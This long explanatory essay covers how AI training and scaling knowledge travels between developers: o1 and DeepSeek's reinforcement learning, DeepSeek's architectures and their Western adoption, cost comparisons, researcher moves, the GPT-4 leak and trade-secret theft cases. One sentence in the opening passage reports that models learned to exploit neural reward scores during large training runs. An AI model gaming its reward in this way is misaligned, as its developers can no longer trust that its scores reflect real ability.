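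The literature suggested several possible methods, and the chart fitted more than one of them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in this stage of training, at first thought that OpenAI had rewarded individual reasoning steps and used a form of search when o1 answered questions. He later reconsidered in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, which lays out the argument that any "search" took place within reinforcement learning. A rival that followed Lambert's first guess would have built a more complicated system than DeepSeek needed. DeepSeek's team avoided using a neural network to score reasoning because they had found that models learned to exploit such scores during large training runs, a problem they could not have learned about from OpenAI's chart.

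Most likely, DeepSeek's own research supplied the method, and o1 gave the company a reason to scale it up. The time this saved can only be estimated, but a few months seems plausible for DeepSeek, because it had the algorithm and a strong pretrained model by the end of 2024. A company that had not begun this research could have saved more time, since it might otherwise have kept using nearly all its compute for pretraining. Besides publishing the chart, OpenAI released o1-preview, which let rivals see the improvement on their own problems.

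### What later papers revealed about scaling

For a year after o1, developers had no published formula for reinforcement learning comparable to the scaling laws for pretraining. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, published one based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Meta had already set up teams to study DeepSeek's methods that January, according to The Decoder.

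Their formula predicts the share of test problems that a model solves, R, after an amount of reinforcement learning compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent, and reaches the halfway point after 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1:

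| GPU-hours | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 18,000 | 56% |
| 54,000 | 59% |

Each tripling of compute brings a smaller gain. OpenAI's chart showed accuracy still rising, but readers could not tell from it what the limit was, or whether another training method would have a different limit.

In the Meta study, Khatri and colleagues found that methods differ in this way, and that some that look better in short runs end up worse in long ones. Greater numerical precision in the model's last layer, for example, raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Other common adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. They combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a higher ceiling than DeepSeek's version of GRPO in their tests. ScaleRL used only existing techniques, including two from the Chinese developer MiniMax,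 so Meta was also learning from its competitors' publications.

The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicting the results of the next 50,000. The actual results closely followed the prediction. The experiments mostly covered mathematics, and a developer would have to refit the formula for another model or set of problems.

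ScaleRL gave followers much more technical help than the chart had. A developer could use the recipe directly, or compare new methods by their early results and abandon the unpromising ones before running them in full. But the study appeared 13 months after the chart and nine months after R1, too late to help the first companies that matched o1. By then, OpenAI had also raised its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, so it had probably learned a good deal about scaling in private. The study therefore likely helped OpenAI less than it helped followers, especially those without the budget to run hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of tests themselves.

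These laws are still less useful for planning training runs than those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, beyond the budgets of most developers with limited compute. Before that, a simpler formula fits about as well, with the score rising by the same amount each time compute doubles. The paper found both formulas highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but more erratic on coding and planning tasks. A developer can use them to decide whether to extend a run, whereas pretraining laws can guide decisions about runs a thousand times larger than the test runs.

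## What did DeepSeek publish, and what did Western developers take from it?

Besides the training method for R1, DeepSeek has published its own scaling laws and detailed designs for several generations of cheaper models. Western developers used some of this work. The clearest case is the French company Mistral AI, which released a model in December 2025 with almost the same design as DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether these companies learned from DeepSeek or already had equally good methods.

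### Scaling laws for DeepSeek's own data

DeepSeek started by repeating Western experiments. For its *DeepSeek LLM* paper of January 2024, it used DeepMind's fixed-budget method with eight budgets, the largest about a thousandth of GPT-3's, and ten combinations of model size and data for each. A later revision of the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the resulting formulas:

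- model size: M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243
- training tokens: D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757
- batch size: B = 0.2920 × C^0.3271
- learning rate: η = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

M is the number of operations per token, not the number of parameters, so M times D equals the compute, C. Using M let DeepSeek count the attention operation, which the usual estimate of 6N operations per token leaves out. With ten times the compute, the formulas give a model 3.3 times as large, 3.0 times as much text, batches about twice as large and a learning rate a quarter lower. The split between model size and text is close to DeepMind's.

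DeepSeek also found that the best division of compute between model size and training data depends on the quality of the text. The exponent for model size was about 0.45 with an early version of its data and 0.52 with an improved version, so with better text, more of any extra compute should go into a larger model. *The Fine Line* (2024), by another team, also lists data quality among the reasons that published scaling laws disagree. A rival can't assume that DeepSeek's exponents, or DeepMind's, are right for its own text, but it can reuse DeepSeek's procedure. It can also use DeepSeek's formulas for batch size and learning rate as a starting point at any compute budget, whereas the GPT-3 paper gave settings for only eight models.

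### Storing less for each token

When a language model writes a reply, it compares each new token with the tokens before it. Each layer therefore stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how relevant that token is, and the value holds the information it contributes. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation and can fill a chip's memory.

DeepSeek introduced a way to shrink it, multi-head latent attention, in its V2 model in May 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the version in V3:

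1. The layer compresses a token's internal state, which has 7,168 numbers, into 512 numbers.
2. It calculates a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position.
3. It stores only these 576 numbers.
4. When the model needs the full keys and values, learned matrices reconstruct them from the 512 numbers.

V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parts of a layer that each make their own comparison. In ordinary attention, every head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

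ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer

latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer

V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes of memory instead of 512, a 57-fold reduction. The chips DeepSeek used have 80 gigabytes each.

The practical advantage was smaller because most developers had already shrunk the cache in another way. Grouped-query attention, which lets several heads share the same keys and values, had become the standard method, as the AI researcher Raschka explains in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. With eight groups, a model of V3's dimensions would store 2,048 numbers per layer, 3.6 times as many as with latent attention. In DeepSeek's tests for V2, latent attention performed slightly better than ordinary attention, and grouped-query attention slightly worse.

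### Many small experts

V2 and V3 are also mixtures of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small part of the model. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In most of V3's layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so DeepSeek could train it with about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

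Google and others had built mixtures of experts years earlier, usually with fewer and larger experts. V3's router chooses 8 of 256 experts, which gives about 410 trillion possible combinations. If the experts were four times as large, the same computation would allow the router to choose only 2 of 64, which gives 2,016. V3's smaller experts can therefore specialize more narrowly. The shared expert can learn patterns that occur everywhere, so the others don't each have to learn them. Microsoft's DeepSpeed team had reported the benefit of a shared expert in 2022.

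Routers tend to overuse some experts. Chips that hold the popular experts then become a bottleneck, while others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

For V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the router's choice. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 if it received too few. Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token and expert B scores 0.61, with one place left. If A has been overloaded for the last 20 steps and B underused, their adjusted scores are 0.60 and 0.63, so the token goes to B. The model still uses B's original score to weight its output.

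In a test with a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised the score on a set of coding problems from 40.2 to 46.3 percent and lowered the score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, from 68.3 to 67.2 percent. DeepSeek then found that a conventional penalty gave the same loss if it applied to a whole batch of text instead of each sequence. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was 2.258 with the penalty on each sequence and 2.253 with either the new method or the batch-wide penalty. Rivals could therefore have gotten most of the benefit by changing a method they already used. V3 itself kept a very small penalty as a safeguard.

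Experts are on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation. It limited each token to four servers and wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating, which avoided most of the delay.

### Fewer bits and an extra prediction

Developers had mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which can in theory double their speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range of values. If one number in a large group is unusually big, the software has to scale the whole group down to fit it, and the small numbers lose precision.

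DeepSeek solved this by scaling small groups of numbers separately, using groups of 128 for the model's internal signals and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters. It also found that Nvidia's chips added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of almost 2 percent in one test, so its software moved the running totals into a more precise format after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

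DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after next. A small extra module made this prediction during training, and DeepSeek added the module's error to the loss with a weight of 0.3, later 0.1. After training, the operator can remove the module or use it to draft tokens ahead, which speeds up replies. In DeepSeek's larger test, multi-token prediction raised the score on a coding benchmark from 44.5 to 53.7 percent but hardly changed the main loss. DeepSeek adapted the idea from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta.

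### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia had modified to comply with US export rules. It reported the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip for each hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
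| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU-hours reported for V3's pretraining are believable. The training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Outsiders can check the model's size from the published parameters, but as Amodei pointed out in January 2025, they can't check how many tokens it was trained on.

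DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and test runs. As a rental price for one training run, it also excludes the company's spending on staff and on chips used for other work. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, but stressed that he could not confirm them. If the reports were right, V3's final run used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips. A rival that used DeepSeek's report could skip some of the failed experiments that DeepSeek had paid for, and avoiding them may have been worth more than $5.6 million.

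### Which Western models use the designs?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its structure, but not the reasons its developer chose it. The evidence of borrowing therefore varies:

| Developer | What it used | Evidence that it came from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Nearly all of V3's structure | Strong |
| Arcee AI | Many small experts | Moderate |
| Nvidia | Multi-token prediction, a shared expert | Weak |
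| Meta (Llama 4) | Mixture of experts, without latent attention | Weak |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (main products) | Unknown | None |

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters, including a part that processes images, with 41 billion active at a time. Raschka examined the released model and concluded that its language part had the same architecture as V3, except that Mistral halved the number of experts and doubled their size. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* also describes its design as V3-style, and NVIDIA confirms that it has 128 experts per layer. An unofficial specification sheet from ApX lists 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a compressed cache of 512 numbers, all the same as V3's. Two teams are very unlikely to have chosen all three numbers independently.

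Mistral's copy differed slightly from V3. According to Red Hat, Mistral's router uses a softmax function, so raising one expert's score lowers the others, whereas V3 scores each expert separately. Mistral also divided text into tokens in its own way, so Raschka thinks it trained the model from scratch instead of starting from DeepSeek's parameters. Mistral still had to supply its own data, chips and engineers. In Raschka's comparison, the model was about as good as DeepSeek's V3.1, released several months earlier. Mistral has since replaced Large 3 with a newer model.

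The American start-up Arcee AI took less from DeepSeek. Its Trinity Large model of January 2026 uses a mixture of experts that *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) calls DeepSeek-like. The experts are again somewhat larger, because larger experts make the model faster to run. But the model uses neither latent attention nor multi-token prediction, and Arcee developed its own way of balancing the experts.

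Nvidia used multi-token prediction in its Nemotron 3 Super model in March 2026. DeepSeek had shown that the method worked in a very large model, but Nvidia could also have taken it from Meta's original paper or from another Chinese developer. We can't tell which source Nvidia followed by inspecting the model.

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is even harder to interpret. Meta's earlier Llama models had no experts, and Raschka considers the new design very similar to V3's overall. But Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two released models, uses 2 large experts for each token where V3 uses 9 small ones, has experts in only every other layer, and keeps grouped-query attention. Llama 4 also came out little more than three months after V3's report, which is too soon to have redesigned and trained a model of that size from scratch, so Meta had probably chosen a mixture of experts before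 the report appeared.

The Decoder reported that Meta set up four teams in January 2025 to study how DeepSeek had cut its costs and what Meta could adopt. That is good evidence that Meta intended to learn from DeepSeek, but it doesn't show which methods the teams recommended or whether any reached a product.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors adopted more of its work than Western developers did, and some did so sooner. Moonshot AI enlarged V3's design to a trillion parameters for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025, five months before Mistral Large 3. In February 2026, Z.ai used latent attention in GLM-5, along with a newer DeepSeek method, first published about five months earlier, that makes each token attend to only part of a long text. Ant Group's Ling 2.5 also used latent attention.

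### Reinforcement learning and the Muon optimizer

Western developers also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. Mistral AI used a modified version to train Magistral, its first reasoning model, in June 2025. The ScaleRL team used DeepSeek's version as one of its baselines. Both groups changed the algorithm substantially, so GRPO may have been useful to them mainly as a simple method that others had already shown to work. Developers had little reason to adopt it until R1 showed what it could do at scale.

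The Muon optimizer is an example of knowledge moving in both directions. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the adjustment, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate weaker ones. The American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators published it in late 2024, after using it to train small models unusually fast.

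It was unclear whether Muon would work for large models until February 2025, when Moonshot AI reported that it did after two changes. Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and rescaled Muon's adjustments to be a consistent size across matrices of different shapes. Muon then needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about two.

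DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites both Jordan's work on Muon and that of Moonshot, which had made the optimizer suitable for large runs. Moonshot had built its own largest model on DeepSeek's design. American companies could also read Moonshot's paper and learn, without paying for the tests, that Muon, an American invention, worked at scale.

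### What DeepSeek published in 2026

DeepSeek kept publishing detailed designs after R1 made it famous. In April 2026 it previewed two versions of V4, one with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens and one with 284 billion parameters trained on 32 trillion. Both still use V3's type of experts and its multi-token prediction, but DeepSeek replaced latent attention with methods that also compress groups of neighboring tokens together. When handling a million tokens of text, the larger version uses 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much cache.

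Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a further reduction. Layers now share much of their cache, and the software stores it as 4-bit numbers. The table shows the progress since DeepSeek's first model. The V3 figure comes from the calculation above, and the figures for the first model and V4-Flash come from the ratios that DeepSeek reports.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
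|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first model | 389,000 bytes | 389 gigabytes |
| V3 | 70,000 bytes | 70 gigabytes |
| V4-Flash | 3,600 bytes | 3.6 gigabytes |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.9 gigabytes |

The figures for the two newest models leave out a small, fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. V3 could handle only 128,000 tokens, so its figure for a million is hypothetical.

DeepSeek also dropped multi-token prediction from the main pretraining of V4.1-Flash and trained a separate drafting module afterward. A competitor that had just copied V3 was therefore using several methods DeepSeek had already replaced, including the original form of latent attention.

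Much of DeepSeek's newest work is about running models on Chinese chips. In September 2026 it released versions of its code libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as an exchange: DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei lacks a leading AI developer that can prove its chips work.

On December 1, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system already handles substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens. The typical reply began after 0.28 seconds and continued at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was cached, so the system would be slower with new text.

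Western companies may also use the code, which supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. But the Huawei support will mostly help Chinese developers, who have trouble buying Nvidia's best chips. It does not show that they can train leading models without those chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei's chips played some role in training V4, but that the share was unknown.

DeepSeek's prices suggest that the savings are real. According to Fortune (2026), in April 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, the larger model, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. Prices are only indirect evidence, though, because a company can add a profit margin or sell below cost.

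### Was V3 unusually cheap?

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that V3 was a normal step in a long decline in costs. AI companies regularly find improvements that act as compute multipliers, or compute-equivalent gains. Most are around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and a few reach 10x. He guessed that together they were making a given level of performance about four times cheaper each year.

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, for "a few $10M's". After a year on the trend, an equally good model should cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a factor of about two in compute, which should make it cheaper again:

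4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about 5 times cheaper. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that." He expected American companies to make similar savings through their own research.

The comparison depends on several guesses. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, and DeepSeek's model comes out about 4 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $20 million and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million. The fourfold annual trend and the twofold difference in quality are also his estimates. As a competitor, he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his main point, that the $5.6 million should not be compared with an American company's whole budget, is sound.

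V3 looks much less ordinary next to Meta's best model of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, used 11 times as many parameters for each token and trained on about the same amount of text, so it took about 11 times the compute. In DeepSeek's own tests of the two pretrained models, Llama was slightly better at predicting a standard collection of text, but V3 scored higher on MMLU (87.1 to 84.4 percent) and on competition mathematics (61.6 to 49.0 percent). On Amodei's trend, five months of progress would cut the compute needed by less than half.

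Both comparisons can be right. Anthropic may already have had methods about as efficient as DeepSeek's while Meta did not. If so, the report was very useful to Meta and much less useful to Anthropic. But Amodei called DeepSeek's handling of the key-value cache and its mixture of experts particularly innovative, so Anthropic may also have found something new in the report.

### When both sides adopt the same saving

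Amodei also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce spending, because better models are so valuable that companies put the savings into training larger ones, and the richest companies can do this on the largest scale. He expected both American and Chinese companies to use any of DeepSeek's methods they did not already have.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, DeepSeek spends $100 million and a smaller follower spends $20 million. DeepSeek finds a method that halves the compute needed for any result. The table shows how much each company would have to spend with the old methods to get an equally good model.

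| Situation | Leader | DeepSeek | Smaller follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only DeepSeek has the method | $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| DeepSeek and the leader both have it | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| DeepSeek has published it and everyone uses it | $2 billion | $200 million | $40 million |

If the leader didn't already have the method, publication increases its advantage over DeepSeek from fivefold to tenfold. The smaller follower stays 50 times behind the leader, but the gap between it and DeepSeek halves. This supports Amodei's argument that a follower that publishes a real discovery falls further behind richer companies.

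If the leader had already found the method privately, publication doesn't change its tenfold advantage over DeepSeek. Only the smaller follower gains, going from 100 times behind the leader to 50. In that case, companies like Mistral benefit most, and Amodei's point about richer developers matters less because they already knew the method.

The example assumes that everyone adopts the method immediately, but Mistral took almost a year to release a model with V3's design. Meanwhile, a company that already uses the method keeps its advantage and can develop the next method. The example also covers only training. Latent attention mainly makes models cheaper to run, so a company with ten times as many users could save about ten times as much money by adopting it, and spend some of the savings on chips.

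## How else does scaling knowledge travel between developers?

Developers also learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, trading rumors, reading leaks and training on the outputs of rival models. A few employees have stolen files. If nobody had published scaling results, people changing jobs would probably have carried the main findings to several well-funded companies within a year or two. Most other developers would have waited longer, because a researcher joins only one company at a time.

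### How quickly industrial secrets leak

The usual reference for how fast industrial knowledge spreads is the economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American manufacturers. On average, rivals knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in some detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Information about processes generally leaked more slowly than information about products. It spread through employees who changed jobs, engineers' informal contacts, suppliers, customers, patents, and the study of rivals' products.

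In these terms, a language model is a product and its training method is a process. Customers can see what a model does on the day of its release, but not how the developer trained it.

OpenAI's secrets lasted about as long as Mansfield's figures suggest. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. A detailed account of the design appeared that July, about 11 months after pretraining ended. OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months. Near the start of that period, news reports described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve some school mathematics problems, so rivals had a hint of it long before they could test it.

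Buck guesses that, for information useful to safety research, working inside a leading AI company is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck already hears a good deal of industry gossip, so an engineer in Seoul or Paris with no friends at OpenAI would presumably be further behind.

### Researchers who changed companies

OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper had ten authors, and four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. So did Ben Mann, who was listed second on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic began with people who had fitted the scaling laws and built the largest model based on them, so withholding both papers would have made almost no difference to this one company.

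Anthropic may also have known about the Chinchilla correction early. Buck and Anders write that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI knew of it before DeepMind published it. They give no source, but Anthropic's own models fit the claim. In December 2021, three months before the Chinchilla paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues described an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It trained on about 400 billion tokens, or 7.7 per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. For the same compute, the two rules give:

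- 2020 scaling laws: about 160 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens
- Chinchilla ratio: about 32 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens

Anthropic's choice was closer to the second. But Anthropic could have wanted a model that was cheap to run, as Naver did, so the proportions don't prove that it had measured the trade-off.

If the claim is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could have made the discovery separately, or departing staff could have taken it from one to the other. Either way, the knowledge stayed private and had no visible effect on much larger companies. Google trained PaLM on even fewer tokens per parameter than OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia used fewer still.

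Arthur Mensch, the third-named author of the Chinchilla paper, left DeepMind and co-founded Mistral AI in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta. The paper had been public for 13 months, so Mistral could have learned its ratio of training data to model size without him. Five months later, Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, and argued in the accompanying paper that developers should weigh the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training it. The founders were already considering a cost that the published rule left out, and they knew how to run a large training project. Investors also gave the company €105 million before it had a product, probably largely because of who the founders were.

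Greg Yang also published scaling research before joining xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At Microsoft, he and his colleagues developed a way to tune training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, described in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. The method adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate so that an update has about the same effect at any width. With the common Adam optimizer, the learning rate for most of the large matrices is inversely proportional to width, so a network ten times as wide uses a tenth of the rate.

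Yang's team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed OpenAI's published model of that size, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining run. The chip maker Cerebras had used the method for some of its models by March 2023, without hiring its inventor. Yang co-founded xAI that July with Igor Babuschkin, another of the paper's authors. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist, so OpenAI learned the method through collaboration before it was published.

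In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to acquire experience on a larger scale by hiring several OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory. They included Shengjia Zhao, who became its chief scientist, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. Meta also hired Jack Rae, who had led DeepMind's Gopher project and contributed to Chinchilla. According to *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025), OpenAI's Mark Chen, defending his company's ability to keep staff, said that Meta had approached half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused. Roytburg also cites an industry estimate that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can advance the best models on their own.

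Meta almost certainly knew about reasoning models before it hired Bansal, who joined nine months after OpenAI's o1 chart and five months after DeepSeek published a method. Meta was more likely paying for unpublished details of the two companies' work, and for people who could find the next method.

### What a person carries that a paper omits

The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had contact with people at a laboratory that already had a working laser, who could tell them details that nobody had thought to write down.

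Language models are easier to copy from a description. AI21 Labs and Naver built theirs from OpenAI's papers and public software, apparently without anyone from the GPT-3 team. They also copied the mistake in OpenAI's scaling rule. The published formula gave no sign of the problem, but someone who had worked on the original small models might have remembered that they all used the same long warmup, and might have doubted the rule for that reason.

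Failed experiments are probably the most valuable information missing from papers. A report normally describes the version that worked, so a rival may spend months on an idea that another developer has already abandoned. Someone hired from that developer can warn the rival in a minute. DeepSeek's R1 paper was unusual in describing two failures, one with a model that scored individual reasoning steps and one with tree search.

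When Meta replicated GPT-3 in 2022, it released its engineers' logbook, another record of what normally goes unwritten. The logbook covers crashes, sudden jumps in the loss and changes to the learning rate during the run. Hardware failures alone caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. A team that had never trained a large model could learn from the logbook what problems to expect, but someone who had worked on the run could also help diagnose new problems.

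Companies guard their data recipes even when they release a model's parameters. Meta's Llama 2 paper described the model's 2 trillion training tokens only as a new mix of publicly available data. A data recipe includes which documents to discard, how often to repeat the good ones and when to introduce code or mathematics. An employee who worked on one may remember the most important choices even without copying a file.

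Judgment takes longer to pass on. Someone who has often seen promising methods fall behind in longer runs, as happened in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests, can guess which early results to distrust, but probably couldn't write down a rule for doing so. That judgment also becomes less useful as methods change, so a company that hires one expert and isolates them from new research will soon have only old knowledge.

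### Waiting periods in California and London

California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The researcher still may not take documents or use trade secrets, but California courts won't block the move just because the researcher would inevitably draw on what they know.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to keep some departing British staff out of rival companies for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. If Amodei is right that better methods make a given level of performance about four times cheaper each year, a researcher returning after a year away knows methods that use about four times as much compute as the latest ones. A company more than a year behind would still learn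 something from that researcher.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston by letting engineers spread knowledge between firms. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that computer workers in California changed employers more often than those elsewhere. But they found no such difference in the state's other industries, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

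In AI, California's rule mainly speeds up the exchange of knowledge among companies that are already among the leaders, because they are close together and can afford the salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Staff move in both directions between richer and poorer companies, but a start-up cannot easily outbid Meta.

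### The GPT-4 leak

On July 10, 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it described as the design of GPT-4, which OpenAI had withheld four months earlier. Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong reported that the model had:

- about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers
- 16 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, of which each token used two
- about 280 billion parameters in use for each token
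- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeated text
- a training run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips

They also gave a compute figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations and estimated the cost at $63 million. The numbers agree with one another:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.18 × 10²⁵ operations

The reported chips would perform almost exactly that many if they ran for 95 days at about a third of their rated speed. But this agreement is weak support, because an author could have calculated some of the figures from the others.

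OpenAI has never confirmed the account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came close to confirming one of its numbers in March 2024, when he said in a speech that OpenAI's latest model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia had reason to know because it supplied the chips. The number of experts, the token count and the contents of the training data remain unconfirmed.

If accurate, the leak showed competitors that OpenAI had built its best model as a mixture of experts, and roughly how much compute it took. Google had already published several such designs, so the new information was that a leading developer had used one for its main product. That may have encouraged others to do the same. Five months later, Mistral released its first mixture of experts, which also used two experts per token. The timing is consistent with the leak having influenced Mistral, but the design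 could equally have come from Google's papers.

Following the leak closely could also have misled a developer. Patel and Wong explained that OpenAI had chosen only 16 experts because larger numbers were harder to train and generalized less well. DeepSeek instead used 256 small experts in V3, with good results. The leak also contained no scaling curves. It described one configuration, without the failed runs or smaller models a rival would need to judge whether that configuration was a good choice.

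### Stolen files and lawsuits

In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board until 2023. She points out that an algorithmic secret may be only a few sentences long, so a thief can find one in a chat. There is no public evidence that the stolen details reached a competitor.

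Knowledge can also leak through suppliers, as it did in Mansfield's survey. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that sells training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could be useful for training advanced models. It would help a rival with the data recipe, which published papers tend to leave out.

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took a third kind of information. While a Chinese startup was recruiting him, he took thousands of pages about the chips, data centers and software that Google uses to train large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to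 help the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand.

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The trial evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Designs for Google's chips are also of limited use to a company that cannot get an advanced factory to make them.

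xAI's lawsuits show how hard it is to separate theft from ordinary hiring. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had planned to join OpenAI. xAI said that Li had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok model, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A month later it sued OpenAI too, alleging that its rival had poached staff and encouraged them to bring confidential information.

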